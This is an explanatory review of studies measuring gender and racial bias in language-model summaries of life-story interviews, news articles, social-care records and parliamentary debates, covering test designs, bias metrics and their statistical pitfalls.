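Some of these results could be due to chance. The positionality portraits show the 20 most common themes for four groups and three models, or 240 tiles in total. Each tile can turn green for an increase or red for a decrease. With a 5% error rate in each direction, about 24 tiles would change colour even if the labels had no effect. A result for one group in one model, such as the one for perseverance, is therefore weak evidence.

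The result for Black men is stronger because it recurs in all three models. If the label had no effect, any differences would come from the random draws, which are independent between models even though the transcripts are the same. The chance that at least one of three unrelated themes falls significantly would be about 14% in one model, and the chance of this happening in all three would be about 0.3%. The real chance of finding some such pattern is higher, because there are four groups, two directions and other sets of related themes that the researchers might have noticed. The study also has at most 19 Black men, so one man gaining or losing a theme moves the pooled score by at least 0.05.

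A psychologist who told the model each speaker's race and gender, perhaps because they were in the study's records, would find fewer stories of growth among Black men than one who gave it the same transcripts without those labels. That is a bias in the faithfulness sense, since the men said nothing different. It is hard to see how learning that a speaker is a Black man could make his story less about growth, although a label can sometimes help a reader understand a story. If a speaker says "I was the only one in my class", for example, the label may explain what he means and might justify a new theme.

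Even in the baseline lists, which were made without a label, faith was a more common theme for Black speakers than for white ones. This matches how the participants described themselves: 71% of Black participants said they were very spiritual and 43% very religious, compared with 26% and 11% of white participants. A model that named faith equally often for both groups would probably be wrong about some speakers. The group-level match doesn't prove that each list is right, since a model could leave out faith for a devout woman and add it for a man who had stopped going to church. To check that, a researcher would have to compare each person's list with that person's own answers.

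Resilience, family and personal growth were the most common baseline themes overall. Subbiah and colleagues connect this to language models' known tendency to end stories on a positive note. If a model calls nearly everyone resilient, the word does little to distinguish one speaker's life from another's.

### Growth and personal growth

The formula treats "growth" and "personal growth" as separate themes. If a model wrote "personal growth" in a man's baseline lists and "growth" in his labelled lists, the formula would count a loss for one theme and a gain for the other, even though the meaning was the same. The finding about Black men combines three themes, which may differ between models, so it matters whether all three became less common or partly replaced one another.

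The obvious remedy is to merge near-synonyms before counting. *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes a procedure in which a language model receives the codes, short descriptive tags for passages, that belong to one theme and merges those with similar meanings. The model produces one table of the new groups and another that justifies each match, and researchers review every grouping. In a bias test, the reviewers should not know which lists came from labelled prompts, because otherwise they could unintentionally merge words in a way that creates or removes a difference.

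Merging too much would also lose information. Perseverance, determination, resilience and hard work have similar meanings, but "hard work" can describe a job while "perseverance" describes a person's character. Subbiah and colleagues rely on this distinction to interpret the work-related words in Black women's summaries, and a merged theme called "effort" would hide it. Reporting the results with and without merging would show which findings depend on the choice of words.

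The length of the lists also affects the comparison. If a model listed eight themes at baseline and seven when given a label, each theme would appear one eighth less often on average, even if the model avoided none in particular. Dividing by the number of themes in each list would correct for this.

### One label per person

Each speaker received only their own true label, so "The interviewee is a Black man" appeared only with stories told by Black men. Each shift is a fair comparison of two prompts, but a difference between two groups' shifts could again come from the labels, the stories or both.

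Adding any sentence might make a model's lists a little more varied, so that common themes become rarer and rare ones more common. If growth was common in Black men's baseline lists and rare in white women's, the extra sentence would make it less common for the men and more common for the women, regardless of what the sentence was. The labels would appear to have opposite effects only because the two groups' baselines differed.

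Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found an error of this kind in their own work. They tested five recent models on job, loan and medical cases that differed only in the name attached. In one check, they reworded the instructions for a subset of the job applications, and applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But the two groups had received different applications, and the ones with Black names had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the others. On the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

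Adding any sentence can also change what a model writes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) put 919 medical questions to DeepSeek-R1. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they instead paraphrased one sentence without changing the gender. They also tested two Llama models, including the Llama-8B that summarised the life stories, on questions about what care a patient needed. Changing or removing the patient's gender had no more effect than a paraphrase that altered a similar amount of text.

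Repeated runs do not solve this problem. In 14 of 24 tests with the Llama models, an edit to the text changed the answers more than the models' random variation did. In 12 of those 14, the effect was no longer significant when Yang and colleagues compared it with the effect of a paraphrase. The method can still find real bias. Changing a biography from male to female made a Qwen model slightly but consistently less likely to identify the person as a professor rather than a nurse.

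The theme shifts may still be real, since a general reaction to extra text does not easily explain why the theme of hard work rose for white men and fell for white women in the same model. But Subbiah and colleagues say that the shift in themes "isolates the effect of language model bias", and their design cannot fully support that claim without a control sentence.

### Every label on every interview

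A stronger design would use every interview four times, once with each label, whatever the speaker's actual race and gender, so that the labels would be compared on the same stories. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) uses this fully crossed design for emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Every patient's record appears in 12 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, and the statistical test compares versions of the same record.

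The design also needs a version with a neutral sentence. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, asked models to rate how polite or offensive a text was while playing a person with a given gender, race, age, occupation and education. As a placebo, they instead gave the model a height, a zodiac sign, a house number and a favourite colour. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, asked models questions whose correct answer was "unknown" because the text gave too little information. When the text included hints about people's identities, such as wrinkles or a habit of prayer, Llama-8B answered correctly 17% of the time and Qwen-7B 20%. When neutral details, such as owning a blue pen, replaced the hints, the figures rose to 93% and 99%. Nearly all of the errors therefore came from the content of the hints rather than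 the presence of an extra sentence.

For the life stories, the neutral sentence might be "The interviewee lives at number 45." The effect of label $\ell$ on theme $t$ would then be:

$$\text{effect}(t,\ell)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\big(m_t(d,\ell)-m_t(d,\text{neutral})\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of all 154 interviews, and $m_t(d,\ell)$ is the share of summaries of interview $d$ that name the theme when the prompt includes the label. Using a share avoids the distortion from pooling. Running four labels, a neutral sentence and a baseline five times each on every interview produces 4,620 summaries per model, three times as many as the original comparison needed, but researchers could then measure the effect of "Black man" on all 154 interviews instead of 19 at most.

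Some labels would contradict the transcript. For example, a speaker labelled "white man" might describe her pregnancy, or a participant might mention a race that differs from the label. A model might ignore such a label or remark on the contradiction. Researchers could keep the speaker's true gender in the label, change only the race, and separately analyse interviews in which speakers mention their race. Each interview would still get both a Black and a white label.

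Even a fully crossed design would not make the labels equally natural. American writers often mention race when a person is not white and omit it when the person is, a pattern linguists call markedness. "The interviewee is a white man" therefore sounds stranger than "The interviewee is a Black man". In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) inserted racial labels into short sentences and asked models whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative. Most of the models they fine-tuned for the task mistook positive and neutral sentences for negative ones more often when the label was "white" than on average across the racial groups. The researchers suspect that the unusual wording caused this, rather than prejudice against white people, but they did not test that directly. If the theme of hard work appears more often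 in summaries for white men, that could likewise be partly because the label is unusual. Listing race with other facts, such as age and occupation, might make it less conspicuous.

### What expert readers noticed

Subbiah and colleagues also asked people to judge some of the summaries, because counts of words and themes cannot show whether a summary does justice to a person. A doctoral student and two undergraduate research assistants in psychology, all of whom already worked with these interviews, read eight of the interviews in full, two from each group. They then judged the baseline summaries, with two or three readers for each interview.

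The readers rated each summary from 1 to 4 on whether it was accurate, whether it had a warm tone and whether it made the interviewee seem competent. They also marked any stereotypes about the person's race, gender or other identity, and wrote comments. They gave the same answer 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.44. When the researchers only asked whether two ratings fell in the same half of the scale, agreement rose to 74%, with a kappa of 0.49. This is moderate agreement, so the researchers averaged the ratings:

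| Rating (1–4) | Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Llama-3B | 2.88 | 2.54 | 2.96 | 2.46 |
| | Llama-8B | 2.92 | 3.33 | 3.54 | 2.71 |
| | Qwen-7B | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 2.50 |
| Warm tone | Llama-3B | 2.75 | 2.83 | 3.21 | 2.38 |
| | Llama-8B | 2.25 | 2.75 | 2.79 | 2.21 |
| | Qwen-7B | 2.12 | 2.08 | 2.17 | 2.04 |
| Competence | Llama-3B | 3.33 | 3.46 | 3.54 | 3.25 |
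| | Llama-8B | 2.79 | 3.67 | 3.46 | 3.00 |
| | Qwen-7B | 2.96 | 2.92 | 3.25 | 2.62 |

Women's summaries scored higher than men's on every measure with every model. The racial differences were less consistent, and the largest was in how competent people seemed in Llama-8B's summaries. But each column covers only four people. If one of them had a particularly chaotic life, or told it in a confusing way, that story alone could produce such a gap.

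The readers found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black speakers, in 21% of those written by Llama-8B and by Qwen-7B and 8% of those written by Llama-3B. They found gender stereotypes in 25% to 33% of summaries of men and 8% to 12% of summaries of women, depending on the model. The readers had read the interviews, so they knew the speakers' race and gender. To see how much that knowledge affected the ratings, a second group could rate masked summaries without it.

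These ratings do not fully match the automatic scores. The automatic scores for warmth rose especially for Black men, while the readers rated men's summaries as less warm. Both results could be true, because the tools compared each summary with its transcript and the readers rated only the summary. If an interview was very guarded, its summary could be warmer than the transcript and still seem cold to a reader.

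The two methods also measured different kinds of warmth. The automatic scale is meant to capture how warm a person seems, while the readers judged the tone of the summary. For example, "He volunteers at a shelter and cares for his sister's children" portrays a warm man in a flat tone. The researchers could have compared the readers' judgements directly with the automatic scores if the readers had also rated the transcripts, and had rated the speaker's warmth separately from the tone of the writing.

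The readers' comments are more revealing than their ratings. They repeatedly noticed that the models left out painful events or passed over them quickly. The summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death. Another summary mentioned the murder of a speaker's father as a plain fact. One woman talked at length about being molested as a child, but the summary did not mention it. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful content, may have caused that omission. The prompt may also have contributed, because it gave the model seven sentences to explain how someone finds meaning in life, which favors describing the recovery over the injury.

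No other measure in the study would have caught these omissions directly. A theme list can include resilience but leave out what the person survived. The researchers had planned to ask about completeness and important omissions, but the readers mistakenly thought the summaries covered the whole interview, not just the life chapters. The researchers therefore dropped those questions and removed the comments affected by the misunderstanding. The study provides good evidence that the models omitted serious events, but no figures for how often they did so or whether they did so more for some groups than for others.

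### Are more capable models more biased?

The readers rated Llama-8B's summaries as more accurate on average than Llama-3B's (3.12 compared with 2.71), but they also found more stereotypes in them. They found gender stereotypes in 21% of Llama-8B's summaries and 17% of Llama-3B's, and racial stereotypes in 10% and 4%, respectively. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that more powerful models may learn subtler forms of bias, and that larger models may not fix the problem.

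Eight interviews are far too few to establish this. The three models also don't form a clear trend, since Qwen-7B was no more accurate than Llama-3B and had the most gender stereotypes. Qwen comes from a different company and has different training data, so its size is only one of many possible explanations for its results. Researchers with enough secure hardware could test much larger open models without breaking the privacy agreement.

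Studies of other tasks disagree about the effect of model size. In the test with hints about identity, Vedula and colleagues scored bias from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning none. Larger open models were not consistently less biased. Mistral-7B scored 0.23, Llama-8B 0.31, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 0.39 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS 0.33. Three commercial models were much less biased, scoring between 0.03 and 0.10.

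Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, found that the link between model size and bias depends on how the tester asks the question. They gave models the same material in two forms. In one, the model had to choose between two people or two stereotypes, for example whether a school should hire Mary or James. In the other, it considered one person or stereotype at a time and answered yes or no. When models had to choose, the larger ones showed more gender bias on three of five benchmarks, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.82 across 12 models. When they answered yes or no, only one of 15 correlations between size and bias was significant.

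A model that summarises an interview describes one person, which is closer to the yes-or-no form. That evidence gives little reason to expect larger models to write more biased summaries, but no good reason to assume they will write fairer ones either. A multiple-choice answer also cannot show whether a model would leave a brother's death out of its summary of an interview. Only a test of larger models on summaries, with many more interviews and readers, would settle the question.

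### Whose judgement is the standard

The study describes the three readers' training but not their race or gender, which may have affected what they saw as a stereotype or an important event. Jørgensen and Søgaard (2021), in *Evaluation of Summarization Systems across Gender, Age, and Race*, had already shown that people's judgements of summaries can vary with their background. They used 975 short Wikipedia biographies and two older extractive systems, TextRank (2004) and MatchSum, which was among the best available in 2020.

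In one experiment, online workers chose the three most important sentences from a biography, and Jørgensen and Søgaard used these choices as the ideal summaries. They then measured how many words MatchSum's summaries shared with them:

| Who chose the sentences | Word overlap with MatchSum (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|
| White men | 0.436 |
| White women | 0.418 |
| Women of other races | 0.371 |
| Men of other races | 0.347 |

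The same system therefore looks better if white men define what a good summary contains. Part of the gap may come from the biographies, because most received only one human summary and so the groups mostly worked on different texts. Giving each speaker only one label has the same weakness. There were also so few workers who were not white that the researchers had to combine them into one group.

In the other experiment, workers saw both systems' summaries of a biography and chose the one they preferred. Most groups favoured MatchSum. Women over 30, for instance, chose it 57% of the time and TextRank 38% of the time. Women under 30 slightly preferred TextRank (48% to 45%), as did Black workers under 30 (49% to 43%). Jørgensen and Søgaard think this may be because TextRank included the opening sentence, which usually tells the reader who the person is, about twice as often as MatchSum did.

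If readers differ this much over which sentences matter in a Wikipedia biography, they may well differ over a life story that includes abuse, addiction or racism. Having a larger and more varied group read the same summaries would show where readers disagree. The interviewees could also judge the summaries of their own lives. They know best whether a summary has missed what was important, although some might prefer a flattering version to an accurate one.

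## Rewriting the document to change a person's gender or race

A label adds a sentence to the prompt, and any extra sentence can change a summary. Rewriting the document avoids this problem. The researcher gives the model a male and a female version of the same text with the same prompt, and nothing in the prompt draws attention to gender.

### Making the swap

The simplest method is to swap gendered words using a list of word pairs. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) used 192 pairs to do this in student essays, in both directions, before asking models for feedback. Some words need different replacements depending on the sentence, such as "her", which should become "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "her coat". A simple list also doesn't distinguish which person a pronoun refers to, so it changes the gender of everyone in the text.

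Steen and Markert needed to change people one at a time for their study of news, so they used newswire articles from OntoNotes, a collection whose annotations mark each name and link it to the pronouns for the same person. A program gave each person a gender and a popular first name from the 1990 US census, then changed the pronouns and titles to match. Last names stayed the same. The program made two sets of 13,660 articles, each containing 20 versions of 683 originals. In one set, half the people in each article were men and half were women, and in the other, everyone in an article had the same gender.

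Rickman instead had a language model, Llama 3, rewrite care records in which social workers in a London local authority had described older people's needs. Llama 3 first copied each text, correcting its spelling and punctuation, and then wrote the other gender's version from the clean copy. Without the first step, only the original would have had typing errors. Rickman then kept only the pairs whose sentences matched in number and word count, ignoring gendered words. This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

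A language model handles grammar and pairs like "lady" and "gentleman" better than a list of word substitutions does, but it might also make unrelated changes. If the check compared only the number of words in each sentence, it would have missed one-for-one changes, such as "refuses" to "declines".

Most swaps change several cues together. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tests how models rank emergency patients by urgency, changes both the patient's gender and first name in its main swap. Two further tests change them separately. One turns "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into "Keisha, 59-year-old male", and the other keeps the gender but replaces "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", another name common among Black women. The second test measures how much a model reacts to any new name.

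### Passages that cannot be swapped

A swap works only if the new version is plausible and describes a comparable situation. *EQUITRIAGE* made no swapped versions of 22 cases, which involved pregnancy or conditions such as ovarian and prostate complaints. Rickman removed records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts (for example, a past mastectomy). Men can be victims of domestic violence too, but a social worker may be right to judge the danger differently when the victim is a man.

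Because of these exclusions, the test covers only cases in which gender should make no difference. It cannot detect a model that plays down domestic violence or leaves out the symptoms of ovarian cancer. The exclusions also favour short texts, because a long record is more likely to contain something that cannot be swapped. Rickman's records had between 200 and 500 words, partly for this reason and partly because longer ones exceeded the computer's memory, whereas real care records can cover decades.

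Rewriting news articles is difficult because some mention historical figures, and an article about "Linda Gorbachev" contradicts what a model has learned about the Soviet leader. Steen and Markert kept such articles and acknowledge that this may limit some of their conclusions. To check whether the rewriting had harmed the summaries, they had GPT-3.5 rate how well each one covered the important content, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating changed by no more than 0.13 for six of the seven models they tested, but fell from 3.85 to 3.50 for Llama-2-7B.

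### Three kinds of bias

Steen and Markert judge a summary against its source and define three kinds of bias. A model has inclusion bias if a person's group affects their chance of appearing in the summary. It has hallucination bias if the people it invents belong to one group more often than another. Representation bias is any difference between summaries of matching texts about different groups. Such differences can be harmless, so they treat representation bias only as a warning sign.

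To measure inclusion bias, they find $p_g$, the share of people from group $g$ in the articles who also appear in the summaries, and compare the groups' odds:

$$\text{inclusion bias}=\max_{g,g'}\frac{p_g/(1-p_g)}{p_{g'}/(1-p_{g'})}-1$$

Suppose the summaries mention 30 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women. The odds are 30/70, or 0.43, for men and 25/75, or 0.33, for women. Their ratio is 1.29, so the score is 0.29. Using odds makes it easier to compare a model that mentions many people with one that mentions few. The larger odds are always divided by the smaller, so the score does not show which group the model favours. It also cannot fall below zero, so chance differences alone will usually make it slightly positive.

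The hallucination bias score measures how far the gender split among invented people is from even. If nine of ten invented people are men, the score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5.

For representation bias, the researchers measure whether the summaries alone are enough to tell the two genders' versions apart. They use the articles in which everyone has the same gender. For each summary $i$, they calculate $u_i$, its average similarity to the other summaries of the same article with the same gender, and $\bar{u}_i$, its average similarity to those with the other gender. The score is:

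$$\text{distinguishability}=\frac{2}{|S|}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}\big[u_i>\bar{u}_i\big]-1$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of summaries, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when a summary is closer to its own gender's group. Take one article with ten summaries about men and ten about women. If 12 of the 20 are closer to their own group, the score is 2 × 12/20 − 1, or 0.2. Guessing would give about 0, and perfect separation gives 1. Steen and Markert mask the names and pronouns first, since these would reveal the gender. They also use different names within each gender, so the score should not rise merely because a new name changes the summary.

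### Why unaltered news misleads

Rewriting the documents takes more work than counting the men and women in summaries of real news, but it controls for differences between articles about men and articles about women. Steen and Markert examined two widely used collections and found that 62% of the gendered words, such as "he" and "mother", were male in CNN/DailyMail and 74% in the BBC articles in XSum. A researcher can allow for this imbalance by comparing each summary with its source, but articles that mostly mention men are also more often about sport, and those that mostly mention women are more often about family.

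To show the effect, they wrote four simple programs that choose sentences from an article and ran them on both collections. The table gives the results for CNN/DailyMail:

| Program | Sentences it chooses | Distance from equal shares | Distance from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any three | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Lead | The first three | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Topic | Six from sport articles, one from family articles, three from others | 0.26 | 0.14 |
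| Sexist | Three, with as many male words as possible for sport and female words for family | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The sexist program looks the fairest of the four when summaries are measured against equal shares, because it adds women to the family summaries and the sport articles have few women for it to remove. When summaries are compared with the source instead, the random and lead programs no longer look biased, but the topic program, which ignores gender, still looks more biased than the sexist one.

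Steen and Markert attribute the topic program's score to the articles. That is debatable, because the program does give women less space, just as an insurer that charges more for red cars can overcharge one race if its members drive more of them. But the program would treat an article about a female footballer exactly like one about a male footballer. Changing the person's gender in an article directly tests whether a program treats the two versions alike.

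### What the news models did

Steen and Markert tested seven models, all now old. Four are versions of the purpose-built summarisers BART and Pegasus, with one version of each trained on CNN/DailyMail and one on XSum. The other three are Llama-2 chat models of different sizes.

Gender had almost no effect on whom the models named. Inclusion bias for gender was between 0.00 and 0.04. If people of one gender had a 20% chance of appearing in a summary, a score of 0.04 would give the other gender a 20.6% chance. News may be an easy case, though, because articles tend to put the most important facts first, so a model can do well by following the opening, whoever is in it. Steen and Markert warn that bias could be greater where choosing the content is harder.

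Among the invented people whose gender a program could determine, between 81% and 94% were men, depending on the model. This matters more when a model invents people often. In the summaries by BART trained on XSum, 51% of the people named had no match in the article, compared with between 1% and 3% for the Llama-2 models.

Many of these names came from the period of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Richard Nixon. Sometimes a model put back the real name that the researchers had replaced, so the test itself caused some of the errors. When Steen and Markert changed the last names as well, the male skew remained in every model, although the score for Llama-2-13B fell from 0.44 to 0.32. BART and Pegasus also made errors unrelated to the swap by crediting articles to people who write for CNN or the BBC, most of them men. BART trained on XSum inserted the BBC contributor Farai Sevenzo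 352 times.

Distinguishability was highest for BART, at 0.21 to 0.24, followed by Pegasus at 0.13 to 0.15 and Llama-2 at 0.04 to 0.09. A score of 0.24 means 62% of summaries were closer to their own gender's group, and 0.04 means 52% were. Since the score does not show what differs, the researchers read the summaries of the articles with the highest scores. BART trained on XSum tended to point out a woman's gender when she was appointed to a powerful position. Its summaries contained "first woman" 12 times and "first female" 11 times, but "first man" once and "first male" never. One summary called a woman her company's first female executive, a detail the model had made up.

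This is another case of markedness, since the wording implies that a woman in power is unusual. But 23 phrases in thousands of summaries are too few to account for a score of 0.24, so most of what distinguishes BART's summaries remains unexplained.

The program that rewrote the articles left words like "chairman" unchanged, which produced phrases such as "Chairman Diane Sasser". Steen and Markert corrected these words by hand in 100 articles and report no significant effect. This holds for inclusion bias, but the distinguishability of Llama-2-70B's summaries rose from 0.10 to 0.26, probably because words like "chairwoman" now appeared in the summaries and the masking did not remove them.

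For race, the researchers used first and last names associated with Black and white Americans. Inclusion bias was between 0.01 and 0.04 in six of the models, but BART trained on XSum scored 0.17, in favour of Black-associated names. If people with white-associated names had a 10% chance of appearing, those with Black-associated names would have an 11.5% chance. Llama-2's summaries were nearly impossible to tell apart by race, with scores of 0.01 to 0.04, while BART's and Pegasus's scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.23. The researchers did not measure hallucination bias for race because they did not want to build a program that guesses race from names.

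*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the gender test on eight newer models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each article had one male and one female version, and the models summarized each version in one sentence. Llama-3.2-3B was rated the fairest, with a score of 0.75, and GPT-4.1 the least fair, with 0.30. These scores only rank the models, because they show how far each one is from the average of the eight. Some models would score below 0.5 even if all eight had almost no bias.

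### Could the test have missed a bias?

A score near zero is informative only if the test can detect bias. To check this, Steen and Markert deliberately biased Llama-2-13B by adding an instruction to its prompt to focus on the women in the text. Inclusion bias rose from 0.04 to 0.71. A score of 0.71 means that if men had a 20% chance of appearing in a summary, women would have a 30% chance.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar check on essays that a model wrote from biographies. It measured the share of sentences that a classifier labelled as agentic, meaning roughly that they show the person taking charge of events. With a neutral prompt, the share was 0.610 for men and 0.591 for women. With a deliberately biased prompt, it was 0.631 for men and 0.288 for women. Reporting the two groups separately, rather than as a single ratio, shows that nearly all of the gap came from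 the fall in the women's score.

Both prompts produced a large bias, so these checks do not show how small a bias the measures can detect. To find out, one could delete the women from 1% of a set of summaries, then 2%, then 5%, and see when the score clearly changes.

Inclusion bias also concerns only whether a summary mentions a person, so a summary that names a woman but omits her illness counts as including her. For a document about one person, a researcher needs to measure which facts the summary keeps.

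### Sentiment in the care records

Rickman summarised the 617 pairs of care records with four models: BART and T5, both from 2019, and Llama 3 and Gemma, which Meta and Google released in 2024. Each model summarised both versions in each pair at six length limits, from 50 tokens to no limit, which produced 29,616 summaries.

One of the measures was sentiment, but sentiment tools can have a gender bias of their own, so Rickman first tested three of them on the male and female versions of the original records. These versions described the same needs, so a suitable tool should have rated them equally. One tool, based on a model called DistilBERT, rated the male versions lower by an average of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was small but extremely consistent, and Rickman rejected the tool. The other two, Regard and SiEBERT, showed differences of about 0.0006, which were not significant.

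Gemma's summaries later showed a gender gap of 0.007 on Regard. The DistilBERT tool could have shown a gap of about that size in an unbiased model's summaries.

The next step was a mixed-effects regression, which separates the effect of gender from differences between the records. In simplified form:

$$\text{sentiment}=\beta_0+\beta_m+(\gamma+\delta_m)\times\text{male}+\lambda_\ell+u_{im}+\varepsilon$$

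The variable "male" is 1 for a summary about a man and 0 for one about a woman. $\beta_0$ is the starting level, $\beta_m$ adjusts it for model $m$, and $\lambda_\ell$ adjusts it for the length limit $\ell$. $u_{im}$ gives each record $i$ its own level for each model, because a record about severe illness will probably produce a negative summary for either gender. $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. BART is the reference model, so $\gamma$ is BART's gender gap and $\delta_m$ is how much model $m$'s gap differs from BART's.

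On SiEBERT, $\gamma$ was −0.009 and Gemma's $\delta_m$ was −0.033, so Gemma's summaries of men scored about 0.042 lower than its summaries of women. Llama 3's summaries of men scored 0.006 higher than its summaries of women, but the difference was not significant. Rickman repeated the analysis on 1,000 bootstrap samples of the records. Gemma's gap was significant in all 1,000 samples on SiEBERT and in 962 on Regard. Llama 3's was significant in 40 samples on SiEBERT and 32 on Regard, which is about what chance would produce.

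The two tools agreed about Gemma but about little else, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.09. Regard rated longer summaries as more positive, while SiEBERT rated them as more negative. A tool that treats "he" and "she" alike may still measure tone in care records poorly. SiEBERT, for example, was trained on reviews and social media posts.

A more negative summary is not necessarily worse for the person. "Mr Smith is unable to wash himself" is more negative than "Mrs Smith manages well despite her limitations", but it may get him more help.

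### What Gemma left out

To explain the sentiment scores, Rickman counted words on four themes: physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective language, such as "rude" or "excessive". Rickman used Llama 3 and Gemma to find terms for these themes in the original records, then removed the irrelevant ones.

The program counted any word that began with a listed term, so "autis" matched both "autism" and "autistic". But "pain" also matches "painting", and "uti" (urinary tract infection) matches "utilise". These false matches can occur in summaries of both men and women, so they probably make a real difference harder to detect more often than they create a false one.

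| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used 5% more terms about physical health, 8% more about mental health and 10% more about appearance for men than for women. Comparing four themes in four models took 16 tests, so some differences could have been significant by chance. Rickman corrected for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. The difference in appearance terms had a p-value of 0.003 and ranked fourth, so its corrected value was about 0.003 × 16/4, or 0.012. After the correction, all three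 of Gemma's differences were still significant, and Llama 3 had no significant differences.

These tests treat every word as separate evidence, but the six summaries of a record will often repeat the same diagnoses, so the p-values are probably too small. Rickman set a stricter standard for individual words, which had to differ significantly both in the total counts and in a regression that compared the two versions of each record. No word met this standard for Llama 3, but 34 did for Gemma.

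The word with the largest difference in count was "text", which Gemma used 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. Gemma more often began a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", where a man's would begin "Mr Smith has care needs". It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It used "despite" more for women (753 times, compared with 478 for men), often to say that a woman was coping despite an impairment.

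Some of the paired summaries show what these counts mean in practice:

| About the man | About the woman |
|---|---|
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck" | "current situation and her healthcare needs" |
| "unable to receive chemotherapy" | "Chemotherapy is not recommended" |
| "a complex medical history" | "a medical history" |

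In the first two pairs, a social worker would learn what had happened to the man but not what had happened to the woman. The summaries in the last pair differ only in how favorably they frame the facts. Rickman chose these examples to illustrate the pattern, and chance alone would produce some pairs like them in both directions. The word counts are better evidence that the differences tended to go one way.

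When one summary mentions an illness and the other does not, the model may have omitted it from one or invented it in the other. Rickman searched all 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a summary used a term that was missing from the original record, 11 for women and seven for men. The difference therefore arose because Gemma left out women's illnesses, not because it invented illnesses for men.

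The model's tendency to describe the text may have contributed to the gap in health terms. An opening like "The text describes" uses up part of a 50-token limit and leaves less room for diagnoses. If that is the main cause, the gap should be smaller in the summaries with no length limit.

The real records are confidential, so Rickman also ran the analysis on about 400 artificial care notes that other researchers can use. Gemma again mentioned men's physical and mental health more often, and Llama 3 again showed no significant differences. The models' results differed even though they were of similar size and came out in the same year, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

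The older models showed fewer differences, but some were striking. From one pair of records, T5 wrote "He is fine" about the man and "She was dishevelled" about the woman. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men. That difference is not statistically significant, but Rickman points out that a single remark that a woman makes unwise decisions could affect how a care worker treats her.

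### When many people speak

A care record describes one person, but a summary of a meeting or debate has to divide its space among many speakers. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, studied what decides whose views a summary includes. They compared how well five models represented the different speakers in 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006, without rewriting any of the speeches.

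Ordinary similarity scores are a poor guide here because they barely change when a summary attributes a view to the wrong person. In a made-up debate about office spending, a faithful summary had a BERTScore of 0.79. Swapping the opinions of two speakers who disagreed lowered it to 0.72, while a harmless paraphrase lowered it to 0.62.

Cunningham and colleagues had another model, Qwen3, extract what each summary attributed to each speaker, and compared each extract with the speaker's actual speech. They measured inclusion by recall, the share of the speech that the extract covers, and hallucination by precision, the share of the extract that the speech supports. Three people checked the extracts for 30 speakers and judged 96% accurate.

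Speaking order had the strongest effect. The researchers modelled a speaker's expected score $\mu$, which combines precision and recall, as a curve:

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}=\beta_0+\beta_1x+\beta_2x^2$$

Here $x$ runs from about 0 for the first speaker to 1 for the last. For Claude Sonnet 4, the three coefficients were −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311, which give a score of 0.46 at the start of a debate, 0.17 in the middle and 0.22 at the end. GPT-5's scores were much more even, at 0.50, 0.42 and 0.40. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured the last speakers and left out many of those in the middle entirely.

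An instruction to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on this pattern. It helped to summarise each speech separately, combine the results by issue, position, argument and proposal, and then write the final summary. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4's scores were 0.38, 0.26 and 0.28.

The order of speakers matters in research on gender and race because groups may speak at different points. Suppose men open and close a panel discussion and women speak in between. A model that ignored gender but tended to skip the middle of long documents would still leave out more of what the women said. Summaries of the real discussion would show a gender gap, but a test that changed each speaker's gender and kept the order would not. The omission harms the women whatever its cause, but the remedy here is to change how the model handles long documents.

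Speakers of languages with less material online also had lower scores. This gap remained when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, although the researchers had expected it to disappear. They suggest that the translations had lost information, since translators often worked through a third language. The gap may also come from the measure, which compares each extract with the speech in its original language, using embeddings that are less reliable for those languages.

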